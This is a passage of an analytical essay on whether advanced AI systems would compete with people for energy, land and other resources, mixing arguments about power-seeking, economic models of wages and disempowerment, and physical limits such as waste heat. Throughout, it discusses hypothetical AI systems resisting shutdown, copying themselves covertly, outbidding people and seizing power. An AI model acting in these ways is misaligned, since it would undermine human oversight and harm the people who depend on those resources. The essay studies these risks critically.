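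He also proposes replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has ten states and the room has two, the best state is in Dreamland ten times out of twelve. So either we can make most agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland, or a clever agent will see that Dreamland's states are all much alike. In the second case, we can't predict much about what agents will do by counting states, and the argument that they would resist shutdown fails.

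Dreamland doesn't affect the two-region argument, which involves no counting of goals. The disagreement there is about the size of Δ, the maximum weight of the agent's concern for people's region. Thorstad says a system that valued green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned, but far from willing to sacrifice humanity. He thinks nobody has shown that the larger kind of error is likely. As one piece of evidence, he told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. That shows what the model knows about human values, but is much weaker evidence of how a system would act over a long task with real resources at stake.

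Tarsney finds some truth in the convergence claim but doubts how much it can predict. He distinguishes three strengths of convergence. Each compares two actions, one of which leads to a higher-ranked set of later choices, such as a set that gives more power. The ranking is weakly convergent if a randomly generated agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked action as the other, strictly convergent if it is more likely to, and absolutely convergent if it is practically certain to. These definitions can be used to argue for his doubt.

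1. A convergent ranking predicts a choice only between options that it ranks.
2. Without knowing an agent's goal, we often can't say which of two options gives it more power. A reservoir might do more for a system that restores forests, and a chip factory more for one that calculates pi.
3. So it can be true that power is convergent and still tell us little about what a particular system will go after.

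The second premise is weakest where one option includes nearly everything. Whoever controls the reservoir, the factory and the power grid has more power than someone who controls only one of them, regardless of their goals. The convergence claim should therefore be more accurate for systems with a realistic chance of taking almost complete control than for those choosing among modest gains.

### Five goals and five resources

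Resource demand may depend on a system's goal, so the table below compares particular goals. In each case, the system pursues only that goal, uses technology like today's, and runs on electricity that people still control.

| Goal | Energy | Land | Fresh water | Chips | Human goodwill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer users' questions | Enough for the questions asked | A few sites with power | Some, for cooling | Enough for the questions asked | Wanted, because users supply the questions |
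| Stay running | A small, steady supply and a reserve | A few scattered sites | A little, for cooling | A few, with spares | Wanted, because people hold the switch |
| Compute digits of pi for ever | No limit | No limit, for power and computing | For cooling, unless something else is cheaper | No limit | Wanted only while people control supplies |
| Make paperclips | No limit | No limit, for ore, power and factories | For steelmaking and cooling | Enough to run mines and factories | Wanted only while people control supplies |
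| Restore a forest | Little | One particular area | Plenty, in that area | A few, for planning and monitoring | Wanted, because neighbours could fell the trees |

The rows agree that every system wants some energy and some chips, and has reason to keep people friendly while they control the electricity.

The goals differ most in how much they require. Two are open-ended, and their demand for energy never stops. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) conjectures, but does not prove, that powerful agents with open-ended objectives, and complete certainty about them, will disempower others in nearly all cases. The conjecture also depends on the certainty, because an agent that doubts whether it has the right goal has more reason to tolerate others.

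The first three systems would accept any land with power and cooling, but the forest system needs land with the right soil and rain. Its goal is probably the most appealing in the table, and it would compete most directly with farmers. If someone had cleared the old forest to plant wheat, the system would need that land. The paperclip system would treat cars and bridges as scrap steel, while the pi system would value power stations intact and have no use for most cars.

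If people lost control of the electricity, the question-answering system would then need them only to ask questions, and its goal doesn't require them to be free or happy. The forest system would need people's goodwill only until it could protect the trees by itself.

Small changes of wording can move a goal from one kind of row to the other. Changing "answer the questions that users ask" to "answer as many questions as possible" removes the goal's natural limit, and might give a system reason to bring more questioners into existence. Similarly, a system with the goal of having the highest possible chance of running for ever would keep adding reserves and defences.

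### Machines, rivals and copies

The best reply to the claim that AI systems would ignore human assets starts with the pi row of the table. No other goal there is more purely digital, and none would use more electricity. Heylighen accepts that data centres need power and cooling, and Goldstein's system without a homeland still needs machines. An asset that AI systems ignore isn't necessarily safe either, as the wheat field that loses its fertiliser shows.

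The three modest rows also assume that the system has no rivals. If two companies run question-answering systems and users go to whichever gives better answers, each company needs enough chips to match the other, which may be far more than the questions require. A system whose only goal was to stay running would face the same pressure beside a pi system that tried to get every watt. It would need enough power and computing to protect its supply, and the amount would depend on the strength of its rival.

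Copying can multiply a small demand in the same way. Suppose a system has no open-ended goal and needs only one kilowatt, but it and all its copies keep copying themselves. After 30 doublings there are about 1.07 billion systems, which together use 1.07 terawatts, or roughly 30% of the electricity the world now generates.

This also challenges Heylighen's argument. If the urge to acquire comes from natural selection, then AI systems could develop it under similar conditions. Among systems that copy themselves whenever they find spare computers, those better at finding them will leave more copies. Selection also needs variation, though, and copies of a program differ only if something changes them, such as further training or a system rewriting its own code. As Heylighen says, selection will mainly favor usefulness to people as long as people decide which versions run. That control depends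 on who holds the chips and the electricity, the two resources that every system in the table wants.

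## The case that prices and property would decide

Many economists who write about advanced AI assume that AI systems, or the firms that run them, would keep buying what they need from owners who can refuse to sell. In that case, a system's ability to pay matters more than its preferences. Even a cathedral, for example, would be safe only until someone outbid the people who use it.

### Fixed factors and rent

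When firms want more chips, manufacturers build more factories, and the price of a chip falls back towards what it costs to make. Land is different because nobody can make much more of it. Economists call an input a fixed factor if investment cannot expand its supply, and they call the income from owning something scarce rent. When demand for a fixed factor rises, its owners collect more rent.

*Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (2024), lecture slides from the Joint Vienna Institute, sorts the assets of an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any work people can do, by whether firms could keep adding more of them. Firms could add computing power and robots, but not land, raw materials, energy or historical artefacts. Energy is the most debatable item on the second list, since firms can build power stations as long as they find sites and fuel.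 The slides also dispute the promise that AI will make everything cheaper. Prices are relative, so if labour becomes cheap, energy may become expensive compared with it.

For the past two and a half centuries, labor was the scarce input because machines multiplied much faster than workers. The talk *The Economics of Transformative AI* credits this scarcity with raising living standards in rich countries to about 20 times their level before the industrial revolution. If firms can copy workers by starting up another server farm, labor is no longer scarce.

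### A thousand times the workers on the same land

Matthew Barnett works out what this could do to wages in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. He treats AGI as extra labour. Let *L* be the number of workers, human and artificial, *K* the machines and buildings, *T* the land and *A* the level of technology. A standard formula for total output is

*Y* = *A* *L*ᵃ *K*ᵇ *T*ᶜ, with *a* + *b* + *c* = 1.

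In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker adds to output, which comes to *aY*/*L*.

Suppose AGI multiplies the number of workers by 1,000, and firms also build 1,000 times as many machines and buildings. If land grew 1,000-fold as well, output would too, and wages would not change. Barnett makes the same point by imagining a second Earth identical to the first, which would double production. But land stays fixed. If *c* is 0.1, output rises only about 500-fold, so the wage falls by half and the rent on each hectare rises about 500-fold. The value of 0.1 is only an illustration, but wages fall and rents rise for any *c* above zero.

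Wages could fall sooner if firms can add AGIs faster than physical capital. Barnett points out that the world's computing power doubles every few years, but doubling the American railway network would take enormous effort.

Better technology can reverse the fall in wages. In the example, they would recover if *A* doubled. Wages rose after the industrial revolution, when innovation outran population growth, and AGI might speed innovation up further. Barnett therefore thinks that wages could well rise for many years after AGI arrives. He doesn't expect this to last, because productivity can't grow forever. Even 1% a year would multiply it by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

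In an economy with only human workers, wages that fall below subsistence eventually recover, because workers die and labour becomes scarcer. With AGI, wages could stay below human subsistence, because firms can keep running artificial workers at any wage that covers their energy. Barnett expects these workers to get more done than people for the same energy, if only because they don't tire.

He puts the chance that human wages crash below subsistence at roughly 1 in 3 before 2045 and roughly 2 in 3 before 2125. He calls these guesses, and they already allow for laws that protect human workers and for customers who prefer to deal with people. The second number is slightly at odds with his argument, which relies on technological progress running out, because he also says we are still far from the physical limits. He is nonetheless broadly optimistic about human welfare, since people could live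 on investments, government payments or charity.

### What it would cost to replace a worker

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, predicts where wages would settle. Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on an advisory council of the AI company Anthropic, assumes that computing power ("compute") can eventually do all useful work and that its supply keeps growing. Before AGI, compute and labour multiply each other, so a better computer makes the person using it more valuable. Once compute can do every task essential to growth, the two simply add up:

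output = *A* × (compute + the compute that people's work saves).

*A* now stands for what one unit of compute adds to output. If replicating an hour of a person's work takes 50 units of compute, that hour is worth 50*A*, because hiring the person frees 50 units for something else. The wage stays above zero but stops rising with the rest of the economy. Compute keeps growing faster than the population, so labour's share of income tends to zero.

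Restrepo's figures suggest that this point is some way off. He puts a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, so 8 billion brains come to at least 8 × 10²⁵. He puts all the world's computers at about 10²¹, based on an estimate for early 2023. On these rough numbers, compute would have to double more than 16 times to match all human brains. He cites a long-run limit of 10⁵⁴ for compute, at which all human work would add a negligible amount.

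People may keep doing some work, such as hospitality or live performance, because the economy can grow without more of it. Restrepo shows that this wouldn't protect their wages, since firms would replace these workers if they cost more than the compute that could do their jobs.

Restrepo also finds that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI. Any group of them could set up a zone without AGI and produce what they produce today, so together they need not accept less. However, he says this argument fails if production needs other finite resources, because the zone would have to compete with the AGI economy for land and fuel.

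The effect on a worker with no property can be severe. Suppose that land is the only scarce input left, and that the machine doing a person's job needs *m* hectares, including the ground that supplies its electricity. Growing that person's food takes *h* hectares, and each hectare rents for *r*. No employer will pay more than *rm*, while food costs *rh*. The rent cancels out, so the wage buys enough food only if

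*m* ≥ *h*.

Humanity now farms about 6,000 square metres per person. A machine that did a person's work using less land than that would push wages below the price of food, whatever the rent, unless farmers also learned to feed people from less land. If machines also needed other scarce resources, both their cost and wages would be higher.

Restrepo answers that AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it didn't, he says, combined wages and rents would still rise, and "we own these other factors just as we own labor". He is right about the total, but higher rents for landowners don't help a worker who owns no land.

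### A guaranteed job at one cent an hour

Many people believe that comparative advantage will protect human work. Under this principle, due to the economist David Ricardo, two producers both gain from trade if each concentrates on the goods it can make while giving up the least of other goods, even if one producer is better at making everything. Here is what a machine and a person might each produce in an hour.

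| | Pages of code | Loaves of bread |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | 1,000 | 10 |
| Person | 1 | 1 |

The machine gives up 100 pages of code for every loaf it bakes, and the person gives up only one page. So the person should bake, even though the machine bakes ten times as fast. Any price between 1 and 100 pages per loaf leaves both sides better off than without trade.

Now suppose anyone can rent another such machine for 10 cents an hour. Ten loaves then cost 10 cents to make, ignoring flour and ovens, so the person earns 1 cent an hour by baking. Writing code would earn her a hundredth of a cent. Baking is still her best job, as the principle predicts, but she can't live on it. In AEI's *5 quick questions for economist Anton Korinek on AI*, Korinek, of the University of Virginia, says the theory shows that trade can benefit both sides but doesn't predict that the terms will be good enough to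 live on. Restrepo adds that Ricardo's example doesn't require both countries to specialise. A country with enough resources makes both goods and sets their relative price, and the machines are in that position here.

Comparative advantage protects workers more if something limits the number of machines. Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* says that people might keep good jobs if AI faced limits that don't apply to them, such as a shortage of compute or restrictions on the energy and land that data centres may use. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* similarly relies on AI running short of compute while people run short of time. If the best uses of a machine raised its price to $1,000 an hour, baking ten loaves would use $1,000 of machine time, so a baker who makes one loaf an hour could earn up to $100 an hour.

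The disagreement is therefore mostly about what an hour of machine time will cost once AI can do every job. Limits on data centres would keep that time expensive and leave more land and power for farms. Governments would have to enforce such limits against firms with much to gain from breaking them.

### Horses and their owners

Horses could still do useful work after engines arrived, but the work was no longer worth what a horse cost to keep, so owners bred fewer of them. According to Our World in Data, the world's horse population has fallen by 40% since 1890, and Europe's by 90%. Garicano (2025) opens *The Economics of Superabundant AI* by asking when humans become horses.

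Economists who expect human labour to stay valuable point to several differences between people and the horses that engines replaced. Engines beat horses by a similar margin at everything horses did, whereas AI may be a thousand times better than people at one task and only twice as good at another. People could then move to the tasks where AI's advantage is smallest, and each additional AI would raise the amount they produce. People can also learn to use new tools, which horses could not. And people own the machines, so they could spend some of the profits on things that other people make. Chess players, for example, still earn a living although programs have long beaten them.

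The first of these differences is weaker than it looks, because producing more doesn't mean earning more if AI makes the product so abundant that its price collapses. Engines replaced horses without being better in every way. Horses can find their own food, heal their own injuries and reproduce, but factories could make engines quickly and cheaply. Raising a human worker takes about 20 years, while starting another copy of an AI system takes a few minutes. People's ability to learn new tools is a better reason for confidence, but only until AI systems can use the same tools equally well.

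Defenders of labour also note that workers have received 50–60% of income for about 200 years, despite constant automation. This shows that economies adjust well to machines that take over some jobs, but it is much weaker evidence about machines that could take over any job, including newly created ones.

The most important difference between people and horses is that people can own property, including shares in the companies whose machines might replace them, though this protects only those who own something.

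### Two households

Suppose two households each work 4,000 hours a year at $20 an hour. Each spends $3,000 a year on food, which covers $1,000 in rent for the hectare it grows on and $2,000 for 100 hours of other people's work. One household owns no land, and the other owns two hectares that it rents out for $1,000 a year each. Then a machine that can do anyone's job for 10 cents an hour comes on the market. Later, AI firms bid land rents up to three times their earlier level.

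| | Before the machine | Machine-hour costs 10 cents | Land rent then triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food for one household | $3,000 | $1,010 | $3,010 |
| Income without land | $80,000 | $400 | $400 |
| Income with two hectares | $82,000 | $2,400 | $6,400 |

Food becomes cheaper at first because machines also do the farm work, but the landless household can still buy only 40% of what it needs. After rents rise, it can buy only 13%. It would then have to work 30,100 hours a year to pay for its food, while two adults have only 17,520 hours between them, including sleep. The household that owns land earns no more from its work, but it can buy more than twice the food it needs because the rise in rent increases its income as well as its food bill.

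So in this example, whether people eat depends on what they own rather than on their work. Instead of land, they could own shares in the firms that own the machines. A government could also give everyone an income or, as Restrepo suggests, treat compute as a public resource and distribute the income from it.

### Losing ground without theft

Owners could also lose their position gradually, without anyone breaking the law. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies serve people mainly because they need people. Workers receive about 60% of American income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, so firms have to make what people want. If AI systems did the work, less money would go to workers, and firms would have less reason to make things for them. Competition would speed this up, because firms that insisted on close human oversight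 would lose out to firms that didn't.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, either because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials or because markets stop maintaining the supply chains people depend on.

The difference between the two can depend on what people own. Suppose people and AI-run firms each begin with half of all wealth, which earns 5% a year. People spend four-fifths of their return, so their wealth grows by 1% a year. The firms reinvest everything and pay nothing to human shareholders. After 100 years, people are 2.7 times as rich, but they own only 2% of all wealth. If the price of land has kept pace with total wealth, it has risen 67-fold, and people's wealth can buy only 4% of the land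 it could have bought at the start. A family that owned land at the start and chose to keep it still has all of it, unless taxes based on the land's value forced a sale.

This result depends heavily on firms whose profits no person receives. In an ordinary company, human shareholders would own the growing wealth, and the danger would be a gap between rich and poor people. Kulveit and colleagues think some AI systems might effectively own themselves.

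*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario where solar panels become more profitable than crops on farmland in more and more regions, until people can no longer get enough food. By then they have too little money or political power to reverse the change. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) cites the role of biofuels in recent famines, a real precedent for the first step. Motorists could pay more for crops than hungry people could, though they had no wish to starve anyone.

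*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that scenarios like those in Kulveit and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment* assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If disempowerment took decades, voters would also have time to protect farmland or tax AI firms. Kulveit and colleagues answer that those firms would use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion.

### Machines that favour machines

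Markets normally penalise firms that waste resources on things nobody wants. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) examines whether this would stop AI systems that favoured their own reproduction. In its model, the supply of electricity is fixed, and people own both the electricity and the firms. Each machine's software determines how much of its output goes into copies of itself and how much into consumer goods. A good machine makes exactly one copy, to replace itself. A rogue machine, which might arise from a copying error, makes slightly more than one.

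If buyers can see exactly what each machine's software does, rogue machines have a price of zero, so firms have no reason to run them and the machines disappear. But Ely and Szentes prove that if buyers' information is even slightly inaccurate, rogue machines always spread.

Suppose buyers can measure the number of copies a machine makes to within 0.1, and the likelihood of an error falls in a straight line from its peak at zero error to nothing at 0.1 either way. A reading above 1.1 proves that the machine is rogue, and buyers then scrap its copies. A machine that makes 1.05 copies on average is caught 12.5% of the time, so its line shrinks to about 0.92 times its size each generation (1.05 × 0.875). But a machine that makes 1.005 copies is caught only once in 800 times, so its line grows by about 0.37% a generation, or 42-fold over 1,000 generations.

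In the model's only stable outcome, machines make nothing but machines and people consume nothing. The price of electricity is then zero, so even the people who own all of it earn no rent. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, call this a "stark failure" of the theorem that competitive markets are efficient.

In the model, people can't change the software, and they keep supplying all their electricity even when they get nothing for it. Real owners would presumably stop supplying it. The result is therefore better evidence that prices alone can't contain such machines than that human consumption would fall to zero.

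A little experimental evidence supports the idea that markets shape AI systems in this way. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), language-model agents earned currency by answering arithmetic problems and went bankrupt if their balance fell below zero. The population in a market that rewarded accuracy developed different traits from the population in a market that rewarded short answers. These were toy markets, and their designers built in the conditions that evolution requires.

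*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models a related danger. Human effort keeps AI systems aligned with what people want, so each system gets less of that effort as the number of systems grows. If AI systems can also multiply without human help, and faster than people do, the human population in the model eventually declines to zero.

### Courts, titles and the state

The economists' view applies only while courts and police protect property rights well enough to make theft unattractive. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) models an economy without property rights, a "jungle economy" in which the stronger party can take what the weaker one has. In that model, an AI system stronger than each individual human ends up with everything, unless it wants less.

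Property titles also depend on governments, which have depended on their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues point out that states have needed people to work, pay taxes and serve as soldiers, which gave states reasons to provide schools, legal rights and the vote. A state funded by taxes on AI firms and defended by machines would have less reason to protect a farmer's title against a richer bidder, or to pay people an income when their wages no longer supported them. Barnett does not rule out that people would eventually lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution.

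Prices must also keep reflecting what people want. Hadfield and Koh note that AI agents may increasingly shop on people's behalf and sometimes choose wrongly. Random mistakes roughly cancel out in a large market. But if the agents share a bias, or if someone manipulates them, prices drift away from what people want, and land and energy go to the wrong uses even though every sale is legal.

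## Energy, sunlight and the land that collects it

People who hold the three views agree that AI systems would want energy, but disagree about how soon that demand would affect the resources people depend on. If a capable system wants almost everything, it will keep adding power plants until something stops it. If prices decide, people will feel the pressure gradually, through higher bills and rents. If most systems need only a modest supply, or can move off Earth, people may hardly feel it. We can't determine from physics which of these will happen, but we can calculate how much power it would take to crowd out farms or overheat the planet, and how far today's data centres are from using that much.

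### What data centres use today

According to the International Energy Agency (IEA) report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before. That is an average of about 55 gigawatts, and about 1.7% of the 28,600 terawatt-hours of electricity the world used that year, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). Counting the fuel that cars, furnaces and boilers burn, the world uses energy at an average rate of about 20 terawatts, and data centres account for roughly 0.3% of that.

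Only some of these data centres run AI, but those are growing fastest, and their electricity use rose by 50% in 2025. Earlier in 2026 the IEA projected that all data centres would use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030. Its *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, raised this to 1,000, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). That is an average of 114 gigawatts and implies growth of 15% to 16% a year. AI facilities account for about three-quarters of the increase.

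The IEA's projection could be too low or too high. The IEA tracks 93 large AI sites by satellite, and their capacity grew tenfold in 24 months to reach 17 gigawatts in September 2026. Once finished, they could draw about 50 gigawatts, which TechRadar's *Power demands at AI data centers set to double by 2030* compares to the electricity demand of Great Britain. However, memory chips, chip packaging and power equipment are in short supply. The IEA expects these shortages to persist in the coming years, and its projection is lower because of them. Developers in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland also plan far more capacity than local grids can carry.

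Efficiency gains make AI's energy use harder to forecast. The IEA says the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, and a simple text answer now takes less electricity than running a television for the same time. But video generation and long tasks by AI agents can take hundreds or thousands of times as much as a simple answer, and people are asking for more of them.

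The IEA also estimates that if AI speeds up economic growth, world energy demand in 2035 could be 1% to 4% higher than otherwise. One percent of 20 terawatts is 200 gigawatts, which is more than all data centres would use in 2030. So for some time, AI's main effect on energy may come from what people do with the extra income.

### How much ground the panels would cover

The amount of land that an energy-hungry AI economy would want depends on power density, the average watts obtained from each square metre of ground. Gas and nuclear plants get a great deal of power from a small site. Solar farms get much less. Averaged over day, night and weather, sunny ground receives about 200 watts per square metre, and panels turn about a fifth of that into electricity. The panels also cover less than half of the ground, because the rows would otherwise shade each other. If they cover 30% of it, the result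 is

200 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 12 watts per square metre.

Measurements are close to this. Bolinger and Bolinger (2022), in *Land Requirements for Utility-Scale PV*, outlined 736 American solar plants on satellite images and compared each plant's area with its output. DP Tribune gives their figures as 1.10 gigawatt-hours per hectare a year for fixed panels and 0.97 for panels that follow the Sun, or about 12.5 and 11 watts per square metre. The output per acre of a typical new plant rose by a quarter to a third from 2011 to 2019, mainly because panels improved.

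These outlines cover only the panels and nearby equipment, and developers usually have to buy or lease more land than that. At Copper Mountain 3, a plant in Nevada, the panels take up 69% of the leased land. If that were typical, whole sites would yield about 8 watts per square metre. Miller and Keith (2018), in *Observation-Based Solar and Wind Power Capacity Factors and Power Densities*, found an average of 5.4 for 1,150 American plants in 2016. Their figure relies partly on older land data, which Bolinger and Bolinger think overstate how much land solar now needs. So 5 to 10 watts per square metre is a reasonable range, and new plants are probably near the top of it.

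| Average power | Land at 10 W/m² | Land at 5 W/m² |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres in 2025 (55 GW) | 5,500 km² | 11,000 km² |
| Data centres in 2030, IEA projection (114 GW) | 11,400 km² | 22,800 km² |
| All the energy the world now uses (20 TW) | 2 million km² | 4 million km² |
| Ten times that (200 TW) | 20 million km² | 40 million km² |

The Sahara covers about 9 million square kilometres and the world's cropland about 16 million. Solar farms powering every data centre in 2030 would need at most 0.14% as much land as crops use. An AI economy that used as much energy as the whole world does today would need solar farms the size of 22% to 44% of the Sahara, or 13% to 25% of all cropland. These could fit in deserts, but much cropland is closer to roads and power lines, and an owner choosing between crops and panels will compare what each would earn.

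At ten times today's energy use, the panels would no longer fit in the Sahara and would cover more ground than all the world's crops. A builder short of land could cover the ground completely, which would yield about 40 watts per square metre and cut the land needed for 200 terawatts to 5 million square kilometres. Wind turbines would need far more space, since Miller and Keith found that they average only 0.5 watts per square metre, but farmers can keep working the land between them.

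### The waste-heat limit

Nearly all the energy anyone uses eventually turns into heat, whether it runs a chip or a train. This heat can leave Earth only by radiating into space. The planet absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight and radiates the same amount. If people or machines add more heat, Earth warms until it radiates that too.

Today's 20 terawatts are less than 0.02% of absorbed sunlight, which is too little to matter. At 1%, or 1,200 terawatts, the extra heat would be about 2.4 watts per square metre of the planet's surface. Doubling carbon dioxide traps a little under 4 watts per square metre and, by the usual estimate, warms the planet by about 3°C. The extra heat would therefore warm it by nearly 2°C, on top of any warming from greenhouse gases.

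Growth reaches this point surprisingly quickly. Going from 20 to 1,200 terawatts is a 60-fold increase, and the number of years it takes at a yearly growth rate *g* is

ln 60 / ln(1 + *g*).

The world's energy use would reach 1,200 terawatts in about 29 years if it grew at 15% a year, the current rate for data centres, and in about 138 years at 3%. If only data centres grew at 15%, starting from 55 gigawatts, they would take about 71 years to reach 1,200 terawatts by themselves.

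The limit applies in full to fusion and fission, which release heat that would otherwise have stayed in atomic nuclei. Coal, oil and gas also add heat, although their carbon dioxide does much more harm. Solar panels on the ground mostly avoid the problem, since most of the sunlight they catch would have warmed the ground anyway, but they add some heat because they are darker than what they cover. Bright sand reflects a third or more of the sunlight, while a panel reflects less than a tenth. By a rough estimate, a panel on bright sand adds about as much heat as the electricity it makes. The heat advantage of solar power is therefore greatest on dark ground, such as farmland, and smallest in the deserts where panels would be least in people's way.

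The 1% mark is a limit for people more than for machines, since chips work well at temperatures that would kill a wheat crop. A cooler planet would make chips easier to cool, so an AI system that didn't care about people would still have some reason to keep the heat down, but no reason to stop where farming starts to suffer.

### Exponential growth and its assumptions

*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) uses the same arithmetic to estimate when energy use would reach several limits. Nachtrieb is at the MIT Sloan School of Management, and Smith works for the rocket company Blue Origin. They start from world energy use of 633 exajoules a year, or about 20 terawatts, and assume that it grows at a constant rate *r*, compounding continuously. The time to reach any limit is then *k*/*r*, where *k* is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the limit to today's use.

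The paper's "Kelvin limit" is the point where waste heat brings Earth's surface to 100°C. The time to reach it is *k*, here about 10, divided by the growth rate, which gives 1,000 years at 1% growth, 333 years at 3% and 67 years at 15%. Because *k* rises only with the logarithm of the available energy, even huge resources add little time. The paper's table of fuels includes the deuterium in seawater, a heavy form of hydrogen that fusion plants could burn. It holds more than 20 million times the energy of all remaining coal, oil, gas and uranium, but at 15% growth it would be gone in under 150 years.

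The calculation is correct as far as it goes, but several of its assumptions are doubtful.

- Its headline dates have the whole world's energy use growing at 15% from the first year, although data centres are a tiny part of it. A separate simulation is more careful and lets AI grow at 15% and everything else at 2%. In that version solar panels cover the land by about 2100, and the deuterium runs out around 2200.
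- Nachtrieb and Smith say that AI used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, but that share belongs to all data centres, including those that do no AI work.
- The 15% is the growth of the past five years, from a small base. They list several things that might slow it, such as rising energy prices, more efficient chips and a shortage of data to train on.
- The formula leaves out the greenhouse effect and so starts from a planet at −18°C. Starting from the real average of about 15°C brings the 67 years down to about 62.

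The last correction makes little difference, and people would be in trouble long before the surface reached 100°C. The assumption about how long the growth lasts matters much more. World energy use has grown by about 2.1% a year since 1964, and no industry as large as the whole energy system has yet grown at 15% a year.

### Boiling the oceans

In the companion pages to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI might boil away Earth's oceans by using them to cool its computers. The online essay *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* also lists boiling oceans among the ways a rapid industrial expansion could kill people.

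The oceans hold about 1.4 × 10²¹ kilograms of water. Heating a kilogram of seawater to boiling point and turning it into steam takes about 2.6 million joules, most of it for the steam. The total is therefore

1.4 × 10²¹ × 2.6 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁷ joules.

Earth absorbs about 3.8 × 10²⁴ joules of sunlight a year, so boiling the oceans would take about 950 years of absorbed sunlight. To boil them in a decade, an AI would need nearly a hundred times the power Earth absorbs from the sun, or more than 500,000 times the world's current rate of energy use.

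By Nachtrieb and Smith's figures, fusing about 0.02% of the deuterium in the sea would release enough heat to boil it, so building enough fusion plants would be harder than finding fuel. Energy output would have to double about 19 times from today's world energy use, which would take more than 90 years at 15% annual growth but only 19 years if the AI system's industry doubled every year.

It's less clear why a system would want to boil the oceans. They can absorb this heat only until they have turned to steam. After that, the planet has to radiate any further heat into space, and at a hundred times the power of absorbed sunlight it would have to be hotter than 500°C, which would ruin the chips. Boiling the oceans would allow about a decade of intense computing at that power. This might appeal to a system in a great hurry, and Yudkowsky and Soares think it would be in one, because distant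 galaxies are moving out of reach. A system that planned to compute for a long time would do better to put its machines in space.

The claim is therefore physically possible, but it describes a late stage of an enormous expansion, and people would be in danger much earlier. A thousandth of that power would warm the planet by about 6°C, and changes in ice and water vapour would then make the warming considerably worse.

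*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that if misaligned AI systems had seized effectively all power, there would be about a 25% chance that industrial expansion would kill a large share of humanity, and about a 15% chance that it would kill everyone. The essay acknowledges that these numbers are guesses. They aren't higher mainly because it expects many such systems to care about people at least slightly. It says a system that did might still boil the oceans and keep people alive in a shelter.

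### Enclosing the Sun

Earth catches only one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so a system that wanted vastly more energy would have to collect it in space. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed that an advanced civilisation might surround its star with collectors. A solid shell would be unstable, so people usually imagine a Dyson swarm, a huge number of separate collectors, each in its own orbit. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, 19 trillion times what the world now uses. By Nachtrieb and Smith's formula, world energy use would reach that level in about 200 years at 15% annual growth, or about 1,000 years at 3%. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a system might also lift matter out of the Sun and fuse it in power plants, since the Sun leaves most of its fuel unused.

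A swarm of solar collectors inside Earth's orbit would reduce the sunlight reaching Earth long before the swarm was complete. If the collectors were spread evenly around the Sun and caught a tenth of its light, every field on Earth would lose a tenth of its sunlight.

A complete swarm would darken the sky but wouldn't necessarily freeze Earth, contrary to what Soares said. The collectors would have to shed their waste heat, and if they used all the Sun's power, they would emit the same amount as infrared. Earth would then receive at least as much power as it does now. It would also absorb more of it, because clouds and ice reflect much of the sunlight but absorb most of this infrared. If the swarm was close to Earth's orbit, Earth would be next to a wide surface emitting infrared and could receive up to twice today's amount. This supports a footnote in which Yudkowsky and Soares write that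 the infrared would cook Earth unless the system aimed it carefully. Earth would freeze if the system sent the heat elsewhere. Farming would end in either case, because plants can't grow on infrared.

The system could leave a gap in its collectors to let sunlight reach Earth, but the gap would have to move with the planet. Collectors nearer the Sun travel faster, and one at half Earth's distance orbits every 129 days, so a gap fixed among the collectors would soon be out of line. Instead, the collectors would have to turn aside one after another as they passed between Earth and the Sun. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this is probably possible, but whether a system would do it depends on its goals and on what the light is worth to it.

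### Computing in orbit

Putting computers in orbit around Earth would be a much smaller step, and companies have already proposed it. In November 2025 Google announced Project Suncatcher, a research plan to put AI chips on solar-powered satellites, starting with two prototypes. In 2026 SpaceX asked the American communications regulator for permission to launch a constellation of AI data centres. According to Nachtrieb and Smith, the application cites the move towards a civilisation that uses its star's full output.

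Putting solar panels in orbit would ease both the land problem and the waste-heat problem. In a suitable orbit the Sun shines almost all the time and no clouds or air block it, so a panel gets nearly seven times as much light as it would on sunny ground. At an efficiency of one-fifth, a square metre of panel makes about 270 watts. Panels for 20 terawatts would cover about 74,000 square kilometres, compared with at least 2 million on the ground, and would shade less than 0.1% of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Their heat would go into space without warming the planet much.

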